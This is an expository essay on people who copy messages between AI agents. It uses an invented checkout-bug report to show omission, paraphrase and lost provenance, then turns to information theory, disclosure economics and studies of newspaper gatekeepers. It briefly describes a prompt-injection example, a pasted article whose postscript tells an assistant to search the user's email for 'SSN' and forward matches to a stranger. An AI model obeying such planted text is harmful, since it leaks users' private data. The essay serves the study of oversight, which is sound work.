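# Humans as Message Relays Between AI Agents: What They Filter and Whether It Gives Control

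## What a human relay between AI agents is

A human relay is a person who takes the output of one AI system and passes it, changed or not, to another. These systems are often agents, meaning AI models that act over several steps, reading messages and using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In the simplest case, agent A writes something, a person copies some or all of it to agent B, and B answers. B receives only what the person enters, so it doesn't see A's original wording where the person changed it, A's discarded drafts, or the person's reasons for cutting a line.

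A hop is one passage of a message from a sender to the next receiver, so the simplest relay, with one person between two AI agents, has two hops. Psychologists study how text changes over many hops by using transmission chains, experiments in which each participant reworks the previous participant's output. Researchers who study newsrooms use the term "gatekeepers" for the people or routines that decide which items pass a given point. A person between two AI agents does some reworking and some selecting, often in a few seconds and without much thought, so it is hard to say in advance whether that person controls the exchange or merely garbles it.

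### Twelve facts about a broken checkout

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout starts failing, and the shop's developer asks an AI agent, A, to investigate. A writes two versions of a report. The developer prefers the second, which contains twelve facts, and takes it to B, another company's agent, to get the checkout fixed.

| What A reported | What B received |
|---|---|
| 1. The checkout shows "payment failed" | The same |
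| 2. The first failure came 20 minutes after release 4.2 went live | "It started on Tuesday" |
| 3. All 40 failed orders that A examined carried a discount code | "Discount codes break the checkout" |
| 4. The shop waits 30 seconds for the payment company's reply | The same |
| 5. In the failed orders the reply took 31 to 35 seconds | The same |
| 6. The customer pays all the same | Nothing |
| 7. Orders without a code go through in 2 seconds | Nothing |
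| 8. The automated tests all pass | The same |
| 9. No test includes a discount code | Nothing |
| 10. In a trial, a 60-second wait removed the error but charged some customers twice | Nothing |
| 11. The server has memory to spare | The same |
| 12. A has not seen the payment company's own logs | Nothing |
| (not in A's report) | "The payment company is probably slow again" |

The developer's choice of the second report is a selection, which means choosing which of several outputs to pass on. The developer also left out five facts while passing on the rest, which is omission. Two more facts were paraphrased, or put in other words, but neither rewording fully kept the meaning. The first dropped the link to the new release, and the second presented a pattern in forty orders as a cause. The guess about the payment company is an addition.

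Given the eight statements B now has, the obvious fix is to make the shop wait longer for the payment company's reply. A had already tried that, and it charged customers twice. The developer did not lie, and B reasoned soundly from the information it had.

Vaughan (2026) points out in *Cross-Agent Context Transfer* that when a developer copies only one coding agent's final message to another, the second agent doesn't get the first agent's reasoning, rejected approaches, test results, error traces, or the unwritten project conventions it had picked up. The second agent will then propose changes that undo decisions the first one made for good reasons.

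Selection, omission and paraphrase become hidden filtering when the receiver cannot detect them from the message. If the developer had kept A's numbering, B would have received items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 11, and could have asked for the missing ones. Without the numbers, the list looked complete. The numbering would not have revealed the discarded first report, however.

### Lost provenance

Provenance is the record of who produced a message and who changed it. The input format of chat models has little room for this information. A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label. The common labels are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for what a person submits and "assistant" for the model's own replies. None of these is for another company's AI, so A's report reaches B under the "user" label, as if the user had written it.

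*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in experiments where pairs of models solved mazes together. Developers train models to behave in a particular way towards users, so a model that mistakes another agent for a user can become too agreeable. To prevent this, the researchers told each model at the start that the user would pass messages between it and another agent unaltered, and they put the prefix "[other agent]:" on everything from the partner. Software carried the messages, so the instruction was true. A human relay can cut A's report by half and still type that prefix above it, which attributes to A a text that A did not write.

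Roles also determine whose instructions have authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guide to how its models should behave, gives plain text in a user's message the user's authority but gives quoted text none. If A's report had ended with the line "restart the payment server", B should treat it as an order from the developer if the developer pasted it as plain text, but not if the developer put it in quotation marks. The spec also addresses careless pasting. In one example, a user copies in an article on productivity whose postscript tells the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The right response is to help with the article and ask about the postscript. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision of the spec dealt mainly with other matters.

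Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should weigh as instructions, from everything else, including other agents and documents that a user shares. Claude should treat an order inside a shared email as information about the email. Both companies' rules work only if the model can tell pasted text from the person's own words. In the checkout case it can't, so B may obey A as though A were the developer, or mistake the developer's hunch for something A found in the logs.

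### Blocking, rewriting and commenting

People who speak of "a human in the loop" often don't distinguish between three powers that a person relaying messages from agent A to agent B may have. Blocking a message keeps it from reaching B. Rewriting it changes what B receives, whether by omission, paraphrase or unmarked addition. Commenting on it leaves A's text intact and adds a remark that B can distinguish from that text.

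If A's report contained customers' card numbers, the developer might block it or rewrite it without the numbers. The developer should have added the guess about the payment company as a comment. If the developer had pasted all twelve facts and written underneath "my own hunch, unchecked: the payment company is slow again", B would have seen the hunch alongside fact 7, which is strong evidence against it.

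Each power can go wrong in a different way. A person who can only block cannot fix a sound report with one bad line in it, so they must either let the line through or commit a false block, which means stopping a harmless or correct item. Rewriting can fix the line, but it is also how the five facts were lost. A comment damages the message least but is also the weakest protection, since B can receive the warning and act anyway. A person who copies and pastes by hand has all three powers at once, and the procedure doesn't record which one they used.

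A relay also differs from an approver. Many coding agents ask permission before they use a tool, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual settings: allow every use of the tool, ask a person case by case, or forbid it. Someone who answers those requests can block an action but doesn't handle the messages the agent based it on. The same person often does both jobs. When B proposes the longer wait and the developer clicks "allow", they are approving an action whose main drawback, fact 10, they left out of the message they relayed a minute earlier.

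Whether a person is a relay or an author depends on where the content came from. Of the eight statements B received, the developer wrote one and reworded two, and the rest came from A. A relay who rewrites enough gradually becomes an author, with no sharp point where the change happens. But a person is still a relay if they could not have produced the report without A and could not defend it without going back to A.

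### Copying between chatbots in 2026

*Pair Programming for Claude and Codex, Without the Copy-Paste* describes an everyday example of a human relay. For months, a developer ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents side by side. Claude drafted a plan, and the developer copied it to Codex for criticism, copied the criticism back, and repeated the process until the two agreed. Links and formatting were accidentally lost in the copying, but the developer minded that less than having to be present for every handoff. The developer thought the results were very good because the two models caught different mistakes.

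fujibee, in *I built agmsg so Claude Code and Codex could stop using me*, reports making the same trip dozens of times a day and occasionally pasting the wrong thing. Xavier, in *I built a relay so my AI agents stop talking through me*, had a colleague at the other end. Xavier copied his Claude's output into Slack, the colleague pasted it into a second Claude, and the answer came back as a screenshot. That makes three hops in one direction, with two people who could each cut or reword. All three writers were announcing tools that replace the copying, so they had reason to make it sound tiresome, and their stories give no idea of how many people work this way.

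A different complaint is about people who forward AI output to others without reading it. In August 2026 the programmer Niklas Gruhn called such a person a "meat proxy". Willison (2026) spread the term in *Don't be a meat proxy*, then noted that Frank Allenby had used it in March. Gruhn, quoted in Carrigan's *Don't be a meat proxy for an LLM*, complains that colleagues answer his questions with "Claude said:" and a wall of text, when he could have asked Claude himself and chosen the context. Birchler (2026), in *You didn't write that, you're just a meat proxy*, repeats a definition in which the person acts "only as a relay". In *Meat-based LLM proxies*, Allenby describes trying to argue with someone who feeds every reply to a model and returns its answer. He finds it hopeless because the model keeps agreeing with its user.

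In these complaints the recipient is usually human, so they cover only the first half of a relay. Belshaw's *AI ventriloquism* includes a case that comes closer to a full one. It quotes the programmer Charles Leifer, whose new boss put Leifer's messages into an AI assistant and sent back its replies word for word. Leifer began to guess what one-sentence summary the assistant would produce, and sometimes used AI on his own comments first, to avoid a slip that the boss's assistant would flag. When he did, he and his boss were carrying text between two models.

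Gruhn advises reading the output, checking it, and then answering in one's own words, which he considers decent evidence of having read it. That seems right between colleagues, but rewording can lose details when the message is passing between agents. The developer's own words turned "20 minutes after release 4.2" into "Tuesday", whereas a meat proxy would have delivered all twelve facts intact. Accuracy and control are therefore separate, and a person can supply either without the other.

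Software that now connects agents directly changes the person's job more than it eliminates it. The developer with the two coding agents now approves a written specification, and the agents then work on their own. If they disagree on the same point for three rounds, the tool presents both positions to the developer. It also saves every exchange in readable files, which give a better record of where information came from than a clipboard did. kody.exchange's *Stop copy-pasting between your AI agents* advertises a similar service, with chatrooms where agents talk while their owners watch and can step in. Filtering continues even without a person relaying the messages. Vaughan describes a program that converts a session from one agent's format to another's and reduces each use of a tool to a one-line summary. The program also paraphrases and omits information, although a user can at least look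 up the rule it follows.

### When a relay has real control

adamthedeveloper, in *Don't Be a Proxy Between Me and Your AI*, proposes a rough test. Someone who accepts the AI's recommendation 99% of the time is a rubber stamp, and anyone who claims to be the decision-maker should be able to name a recent disagreement and the reason for it. The second half of this is better than the first. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, a perfect checker will also agree 99 times. What separates the checker from the rubber stamp is the remaining case, which is why researchers measure a catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer stops.

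*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a fuller standard. It concerns people who supervise high-risk AI systems, as the European Union's AI Act requires, and it takes the purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. On its account, a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (knowledge of the relevant facts), self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together amount to moral responsibility. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The developer is not an appointed overseer, but the conditions apply to a relay with little adjustment.

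Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. An observer lacks it, and so does anyone whose choices only seem to matter. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give a malfunctioning stop button as an example. The developer has plenty of causal power while B depends on what the developer pastes. If B had access to the shop's order records, the developer would lose much of that power, and withholding fact 6 would be close to a pseudo-option, because B could discover for itself that customers paid for failed orders.

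Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. The developer could safely have forgotten that the server had memory to spare, but not fact 10. A developer who skimmed the report and dropped the 60-second trial as a detail had the power to prevent the double charges without knowing it. Power and knowledge may also be linked in how people experience the job. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. This finding concerns how participants felt, which may differ from what they knew.

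Self-control may be the hardest condition for a relay to keep up. The person must be able to decide on a course, follow it through and stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on the psychology of work, connects self-control with stimulating tasks and autonomy. Copying and pasting messages dozens of times a day offers neither. When fujibee pasted the wrong text, the decision about what to send may have been good, but fujibee failed to carry it out.

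Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which here means getting B what it needs for a safe repair. Sterz and colleagues warn about people with two roles, such as a personnel manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfair selection. The developer may be in the same position. If the developer signed off release 4.2, "It started on Tuesday" is convenient wording because it doesn't mention the release. B can't tell whether the developer shortened that line to save time or to avoid mentioning the release, and neither can anyone else without A's original report.

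## What theory says a go-between can remove, add or reveal

B cannot see what the developer did to A's report, but some limits apply regardless. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, gives an upper limit on how much of a report can survive being passed on. Economists have studied the related question of what people pass on, and how receivers interpret it, when the two sides want different things. Most of this work predates AI agents, and several of its assumptions do not hold in a relay.

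### A relay who knows only the message

Let X be the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the payment company is to blame for the failures. Y is A's report on it, and Z is the text that reaches B. If the developer makes Z from Y and nothing else, the three form a chain, X→Y→Z, in which X can affect Z only through Y. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. For any such chain,

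I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data-processing inequality. The developer can shorten, reorder or polish the report, but B can't learn more about the payment company from the result than it could from the original report.

If yes and no are equally likely and A is right 80% of the time, the uncertainty left after reading A's report is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, so the report carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information. If a careless developer then reverses one report in ten, the text B receives is right when A was right and the developer left the answer alone (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or when A was wrong and the reversal corrected it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). The text is therefore right 74% of the time and carries 0.17 bits. Accuracy has dropped by only six percentage points, but more than a third of the information is lost. With a second, equally careless person relaying the text, as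 there could have been in Xavier's exchange over Slack, it is right 69% of the time and carries 0.11 bits.

These figures describe what a receiver could learn if it knew how often the relay makes errors. B doesn't know this, so it will trust a 74% reliable message as if it were 80% reliable. It therefore loses information and is overconfident about what remains.

*Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) applies the inequality to chains of people and models that summarise each other's text. It stresses that the inequality rules out an increase in information but does not require a decrease. Neither a perfect copy nor a cut that has no bearing on the question loses relevant information. For convenience, the paper also assumes that each step depends only on the text from the step before, an assumption that a well-informed relay breaks.

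*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the inequality to compare one agent that has the full context with a team whose members pass each other messages. The single agent could always write the message itself and then decide as the receiver would have, so in principle it can't do worse than the team. Taken literally, this means the developer should paste A's entire session into B.

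*PACE* (2026) sets two practical conditions, that both arrangements have the same budget for reasoning and that the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. A short message can therefore work better than a complete one if B handles long inputs badly. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes information that the message lost from information that arrived but that the receiver failed to use. It also found that a shorter message can make the receiver do more reasoning, so a relay who trims A's report to save B effort may make B work harder. Twelve facts would hardly overload B, so overload does not justify the developer's cuts, though it might justify cutting ten thousand lines of server logs.

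### A relay who knows something else

The inequality no longer applies when the developer has their own evidence, W, because information about X can then reach B by a second route. The limit rises to I(X;Y,W), the information about X in A's report and the developer's evidence combined.

Suppose that the developer's hunch about the payment company is right 70% of the time and that its errors are unrelated to A's. If the developer sends the hunch in place of A's report, B gets 0.12 bits instead of 0.28. If the developer pastes the report and adds the hunch as a labelled comment, B gets 0.35. With both, B's best guess is still always A's answer, so it is still right 80% of the time. But when A and the developer agree, which happens in 62% of cases, the answer is 90% likely to be right, and when they disagree it is only 63% likely. B can therefore act when they agree and investigate when they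 disagree.

An honest comment, then, never harms an ideal receiver, but a silent correction can. When A is right 80% of the time, it gives four right answers for every wrong one, so a developer who fixes half of the wrong answers improves overall accuracy only if they spoil fewer than one in eight of the right ones. If A is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to one in 38. As agents improve, people who edit their answers need better judgement to avoid lowering accuracy.

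The value of a correction also depends on what B is trying to learn. A correction can give B more information about the shop but less about what A concluded. Someone repairing a checkout would want the correction, but a researcher testing A's abilities would want the original text, including its mistakes.

### Choosing among drafts

A relay can add information without writing anything, by choosing which draft to send. Suppose A writes n drafts without access to what the developer knows, and the developer picks one. There are only n possible picks, so the pick can carry at most log₂ n bits of the developer's own information: one bit for two drafts, two bits for four, and about ten for a thousand. If one of A's drafts had blamed the discount codes and the other the payment company, a developer who knew that release 4.2 had changed how discounts work could have passed that knowledge on by sending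 the draft about discounts, and B would have taken it as A's finding.

The developer's choice among n drafts carries the full log₂ n bits only if every draft is equally likely to be chosen and B can infer the reason for the choice from the text. If two drafts differ only in layout, B can learn only about the developer's taste in layout. Even the maximum is small. A choice among a thousand drafts carries at most about 10 bits, while a model's choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word) carries at most about 15 to 17, according to *Beyond tokens* (2026). One word written by the developer could therefore, in principle, carry more than the choice among drafts.

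A few bits can nevertheless change what B sees of A by a great deal. AI researchers know this kind of choice as best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n outputs from a model, scores them and keeps the best. They measure its effect by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the kept outputs are distributed like the model's ordinary ones and grows as the two distributions move apart. A formula that many papers used for this divergence is

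ln n − (n−1)/n,

in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. It gives 0.64 for four drafts and 3.6 for a hundred.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far smaller. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and a chooser prefers 1. The formula keeps growing with n, the number of answers drawn, but the true divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), its value when the output is always 1.

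The formula is almost exact when the model is unlikely to repeat itself. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For four long reports, when no report has more than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing word for word, the error is at most 0.000024. So the formula suits a developer who ranks long drafts, but not one who picks among yes/no answers.

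*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the bound from data-processing inequalities and extends it to other measures. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence changes the bound to n − 1 − ln n, which for a hundred drafts is about 94 instead of 3.6. It is so much larger because it heavily weights outputs that selection almost eliminates. Without selection, a draft from the worst tenth of A's output reaches B one time in ten. If the developer always sends the best of four, such a draft reaches B one time in 10,000, because all four drafts would have to be that bad. B, or anyone else who judges A by what arrives, therefore gets almost no evidence of how A fails.

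Suppose model A answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the developer asks it that question in four separate sessions and can always recognise a correct answer. The chance that all four answers are wrong is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the developer has a correct answer to send 76% of the time. If answers are classed only as right or wrong, this is a divergence of 0.45 nats, within the limit of 0.64. The 76% depends on both A and the developer's selection, so if B starts calling A directly, it will get a correct answer only 30% of the time.

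Real judges make mistakes, which quickly lower the figure. Suppose the developer approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and picks at random among the approved answers, or among all four if none is approved. The answer that reaches B is then right 55% of the time. More tries would raise this a little, but never above 63%, the share of approved answers that are right. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves a related limit for "soft" best-of-n, where higher-scoring outputs are more likely, but not certain, to be picked. Drawing more outputs can't shift the result beyond a point set by how strongly the chooser favours high scores.

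The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If A always answers the same three questions in ten correctly and always fails the other seven, asking four times doesn't help, and even a perfect judge can only reach 30%. Most models fall between these extremes, so choosing among four answers usually helps less than calculated. Researchers who carry messages during AI tests sometimes choose among outputs, and when their choices become training data, the resulting shift can repeat from one model to the next.

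### What B can learn from a gap

A receiver such as B can learn a lot from an omission if it knows that the sender had something to say. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who earns more when the customer buys more. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them, but he can't misreport them. If reporting is free and the customer can detect any withholding, the customer should assume that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result in the same year.

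Suppose that A's repair passed one, two, three or four of four tests, each equally likely, and that the developer wants B to think well of the repair. The developer can leave the score out but can't falsify it, and B knows that the developer has it. If B took silence to mean an average score of 2.5, a developer with a 3 or a 4 would do better by reporting it. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so a developer with a 2 would report it too. Silence would then mean a 1, so a developer with a 1 would gain nothing by hiding it.

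Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers nonetheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His explanation was that shareholders can't be sure the manager has a forecast. The same doubt lets a developer hide a low score. Suppose that half the time A never ran the tests, so there is no score to report. B knows how often this happens, but not whether it happened this time. Developers with a 1 or a 2 now stay silent, because B can't distinguish them from developers who have no score. When B hears nothing, its best estimate is 2.17, more than twice the worst repair's score.

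A hidden relay fits Dye's case, and often a worse version of it. Dye's shareholders know that managers sometimes withhold information, so they value the firm slightly lower. A model that treats A's report as complete makes no such adjustment and would estimate the missing score at 2.5. In the checkout case, B could not infer bad news from the missing 60-second trial because it had no indication that A had run one.

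B would do better to find out what the developer holds than to become more suspicious. Milgrom's salesman has a motive to hide bad news, but a developer may leave the same gap by dropping a fact to save space, without meaning to mislead. If B treated every gap as bad news, it would reject many sound reports. Numbering the facts would help B notice omissions, especially if A also stated the total. Since the developer might remove the total, B would need to get it directly from A or from a stored copy.

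### When noise helps

Milgrom's salesman can hide facts but can't invent them. A person who paraphrases A's report can do both, and B usually can't check. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning that the sender can say anything without penalty and the message proves nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into disclosure of verifiable facts, as with Milgrom's salesman, and cheap talk.

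Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) founded the study of cheap talk. It showed that a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose A's job needs some fraction of a shared server, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and B decides how much to allocate. B wants to match the need exactly, but A wants a tenth of the server more than it needs. If B believed exact figures, A would add the extra tenth, so B can't trust exact figures.

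With one message, A and B do best by using two words, "small" for needs below 0.3 and "large" for needs above. B then allocates the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If a job needs exactly 0.3, A prefers an allocation of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so A has no reason to lie at the boundary or anywhere else. B's average squared error is 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 if A sent nothing.

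Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that an unreliable channel can improve on this. In their version of the example, the channel replaces one message in 126 at random, and A can usefully distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32. B knows that a message meaning "tiny" might be a garbled message about a bigger job, so it allocates 0.10 instead of 0.02, the middle of the range. The larger allocation makes it worthwhile for A to admit that a job is tiny. B's average squared error falls to 0.0300.

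Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, studied a neutral mediator who hears the sender and then recommends an action to the receiver. They concluded that the mediator should both filter the information and add noise to it. If b is the difference between what the sender and the receiver want, no mediator can bring the average squared error below b(1−b)/3 for b up to one half. When b is 0.1, this limit is 0.0300. The unreliable channel already reaches that limit, but it improves on direct talk by less than 3%.

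The benefit is larger when aims are further apart. For b from a quarter up to a half, direct talk conveys nothing, but noisy talk still conveys something. At b = 0.3, the best mediator cuts the error from 0.0833 to 0.07. For smaller differences, *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that a single direct message matches the best mediator at particular values of b, such as 1/8 and 1/18, and does worse at values in between. Goltsman and colleagues found that when the two sides can talk for as long as they like, direct talk does as well as mediation exactly when the conflict is low.

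The logic is easier to see with only two possible states, a case that *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) tested with human players. The sender knew whether the state was s or t, and the receiver could choose a response suited to s, a response suited to t, or a compromise. With no information, the receiver did best to compromise, which gave each side 95 points on average. Honest direct talk would have been unstable because a sender in state t would earn 10 points by admitting it and 80 by claiming the state was s.

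The experimenters then added a mechanical mediator. It always passed on the message "t", but it changed the message "s" to "t" half the time. A receiver who heard "t" could no longer be sure of the state and so compromised, which is what the sender in t wanted. That sender could now expect 130 points from telling the truth and 105 from lying. A sender in s also did better by telling the truth. If everyone played as the theory predicts, senders would average 107.5 points and receivers 100, both more than they would get without communication.

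The gain was moderate in the laboratory. A substantial share of senders concealed the state even with the mediator, and receivers read too much into the messages with or without the mediator. On average, receivers earned less than they could have expected to earn by ignoring every message and compromising. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Mediated Talk*, connect the idea to an old survey technique. A respondent rolls a die in private, and the roll decides which of two opposite questions they answer. A "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent has the embarrassing trait, so they have less reason to lie, and the researcher can still estimate how common the trait is.

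A mediator can also encourage honesty by controlling what goes back to the sender. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), competing firms have private knowledge of demand, and under some conditions their public statements convey nothing. A mediator can still get them to reveal information by giving more informative recommendations to firms that report low demand. A person between two companies' agents could try the same, provided the agents had no other way to exchange information.

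In other settings, a mediator can do little good. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) proved in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* that when the sender knows everything relevant and the receiver has only two possible actions, a mediator benefits neither of them compared with a long direct conversation. An agent deciding whether to allow or refuse a request would be such a receiver. When sender and receiver want the same thing, noise only does harm. Blume, Board and Kawamura calculate that if a tenth of messages then fail, communication loses a tenth of its value, even if the receiver can recognise every failure.

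### How an AI-to-AI relay fits these assumptions

A and B are both supposed to repair the same checkout. Unless one of them has picked up an aim of its own, there is no conflict for noise to soften, and the developer's slips only do damage. Agents that work for a buyer and a seller do have conflicting aims, but a hidden relay would still not be the mediator the theory describes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that in mediated communication the sender commits to the design of the noisy channel before deciding what to put into it. In the server example, B can be generous about "tiny" jobs only because it knows how often messages go astray. If a person decides line by line what to cut, neither agent has anything like that to rely on.

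Software can meet some of these conditions more easily than a person. The table compares the developer with a program that follows a published rule, such as the session converter Vaughan describes.

| Assumption | Developer copying by hand | Program with a published rule |
|---|---|---|
| The relay uses nothing but A's message | No, the developer knows the shop | Yes, if the program has no other source |
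| B knows what the relay holds | No | Only if the program states what it left out |
| The relay can withhold but not falsify | No | Yes if it only cuts, no if it paraphrases |
| The relay follows a fixed rule that both agents know | No | Yes, if both agents have the rule |

The economic models also assume that the sender, here A, anticipates how the receiver will react and chooses its words accordingly. If A doesn't know that a person will cut its report, it can't prepare for that, for instance by putting the double charges in the first line.

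The developer meets none of the table's four conditions, but failing the first can be an advantage because someone who knows the shop can tell B things that A never found out. A program that works from A's message alone can at best preserve the information in it.

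## Field studies of human gatekeepers in newsrooms, clinics and organisations

Researchers have watched people shorten and reword messages for others in newspaper offices and hospitals. In none of these studies did people relay messages between AI systems, but the studies show what people leave out when they are doing a real job and the receiver depends on them.

### Lewin's channels and gates

The idea of a gatekeeper comes from a wartime study of food. In 1942 the psychologist Kurt Lewin had a team interview 107 housewives in a midwestern American town. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), he reasoned that families eat most of what reaches the table, so explaining why people eat what they do mainly requires explaining how food gets there. It arrives through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning, each with several steps. At each step somebody lets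 the food through or keeps it out, and Lewin called that person the gatekeeper. Wives controlled every channel except gardening, although their husbands' and children's tastes influenced what they chose.

Lewin noticed that the forces acting on an item can reverse once it passes through a gate. The high price of meat discourages a housewife from buying it, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her take care that nobody wastes it. He also noticed that many things never come up for a decision. Live grasshoppers are edible, but an American housewife in 1942 did not consider them, because she did not think of them as food. A list of what a gatekeeper rejected would therefore miss whatever the gatekeeper never considered. A developer who thinks of a bug report as "the error and its cause" may likewise leave out A's remark about the logs it hasn't seen, without ever deciding to.

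In his last article, Lewin extended the idea to news. He wrote that either impartial rules or a gatekeeper may govern a gate, and that the first task is to identify the gatekeepers.

### A week with Mr. Gates

David Manning White, a journalism researcher, took up that task by studying a wire editor, who chose which stories from national news agencies a local newspaper would print. In *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964, a reprint of his 1950 article), he called the man "Mr. Gates". Mr. Gates was in his forties, had about 25 years' experience, and worked for a morning paper that sold 30,000 copies in an industrial midwestern city. For a week in February 1949, he kept every story he rejected in a box. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he wrote on each story why he had rejected it, if he could remember.

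Three agencies sent Mr. Gates about 11,900 column inches of copy that week. He used 1,297 and rejected the other 89%. White concluded that the choice of news was "highly subjective" and rested on the editor's own experiences, attitudes and expectations. Some of Mr. Gates's notes support this. He wrote "He's too Red" on one story, "Don't care for suicides" on another, and "Never use this" on a story about the Townsend Plan, a pension scheme he distrusted. Asked about his prejudices, he named President Truman's economics, daylight saving time, warm beer and "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome".

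In White's tally, however, Mr. Gates attributed more rejections to lack of space than to his own opinion of the stories. Of the 1,333 reasons he gave, 640 (48%) amounted to a lack of space, and another 172 were that he was waiting for a later or fuller story. Only 423, under a third, were that the story was dull, trivial, propaganda or otherwise not worth printing.

Mr. Gates's own account of his reasons is not entirely reliable, though. One evening all three agencies sent a story in which an American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, criticised their coverage of a trial in Hungary. Mr. Gates rejected the first version as propaganda. On the second he wrote "No space—pure propaganda", and on the third only "Would pass". If only the third version had arrived, White would have had no sign of what the editor objected to. A relay who had to give a reason for every cut might also write "too long" when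 the real reason was different.

The order in which stories arrived also mattered. A story with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven might not be worth the remaining space at eleven. When Mr. Gates could choose between versions of the same event, he almost always took the one with fewer figures. That preference is defensible when editing a front page for the general public, but in the checkout case it would have removed the "31 to 35 seconds" that made the payment company's delay worth investigating.

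White studied only one editor, so he could not separate Mr. Gates's peculiarities from what any wire editor would have done with the same copy. Laboratory transmission chains can give many people the same text, but they lack a real deadline and a real page to fill. Reporters and agency editors had also filtered the stories before they reached Mr. Gates, so the 89% rejection rate covers only the last stage of selection. White measured how often Mr. Gates rejected stories, but not how many bad stories he caught or how many good ones he wrongly blocked.

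### Taste, supply and routine

In 1966 Paul Snider repeated the study over five days with Mr. Gates, who was then 63 and still at the same desk. *På återbesök hos Mr. Gates* (Spetz, 1967) summarised the results for a Swedish government board concerned with psychological defence.

| | February 1949 | October 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Days studied | 7 | 5 |
| News agencies | 3 | 1 |
| Column inches received | 11,910 | 1,971 |
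| Column inches used | 1,297 (11%) | 631 (32%) |
| Human-interest stories, share received | 35% | 14% |
| Human-interest stories, share used | 23% | 14% |
| War news, share received | 4% | 15% |
| War news, share used | 6% | 18% |

The same man now used almost a third of the copy he received, up from a ninth. This probably reflects the smaller supply rather than a change in his personality, since two of the three agencies had gone and the daily flow of copy had shrunk by more than three quarters. Outside events also explain much of the change in content. The United States was at war in Vietnam, and two widely reported trials lifted crime from last to second among the thirteen categories he printed.

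House rules also limited what Mr. Gates could select. His paper had merged with its evening rival, and the joint Saturday edition could not carry follow-ups to Friday evening's stories. On the Friday that Snider studied, 35% of the incoming copy was about storms in Texas, and Mr. Gates had to use it. With only one agency, he could no longer choose the best-written version of a story, so he sometimes had to re-edit the one he had. A developer who gets one draft from agent A instead of four similarly has less to select from and more temptation to rewrite.

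Categories that supplied more copy tended to get more space in the paper. When the thirteen categories are ranked by space received and by space used, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.64 for White's week and 0.80 for Snider's, where 1 would mean an identical order. Whitney (1982) cites a stronger result by Gold and Simmons, who studied 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press wire for news from outside their area. The mix of news these papers printed closely followed the mix on the wire, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.915 on a scale from 0 to 1.

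Supply seems to settle much of what subjects a paper covers, but the editor can still influence which stories it prints on each subject. An editor who prints a tenth of the stories in each category by drawing lots would reproduce the wire's mix exactly, and so would one who prints the tenth he agrees with. A match in the mix of categories therefore can't show why one political story got in and another didn't.

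Other editors could reject stories but seemed to exercise little control over the news. Gieber (1956) studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies, who were supposed to choose news that suited their readers' needs. According to White's later introduction to his own study, Gieber found that these editors were "passive", made no truly critical examination of the incoming news and had no real perception of their audience. A similar group of editors in Indiana was no different.

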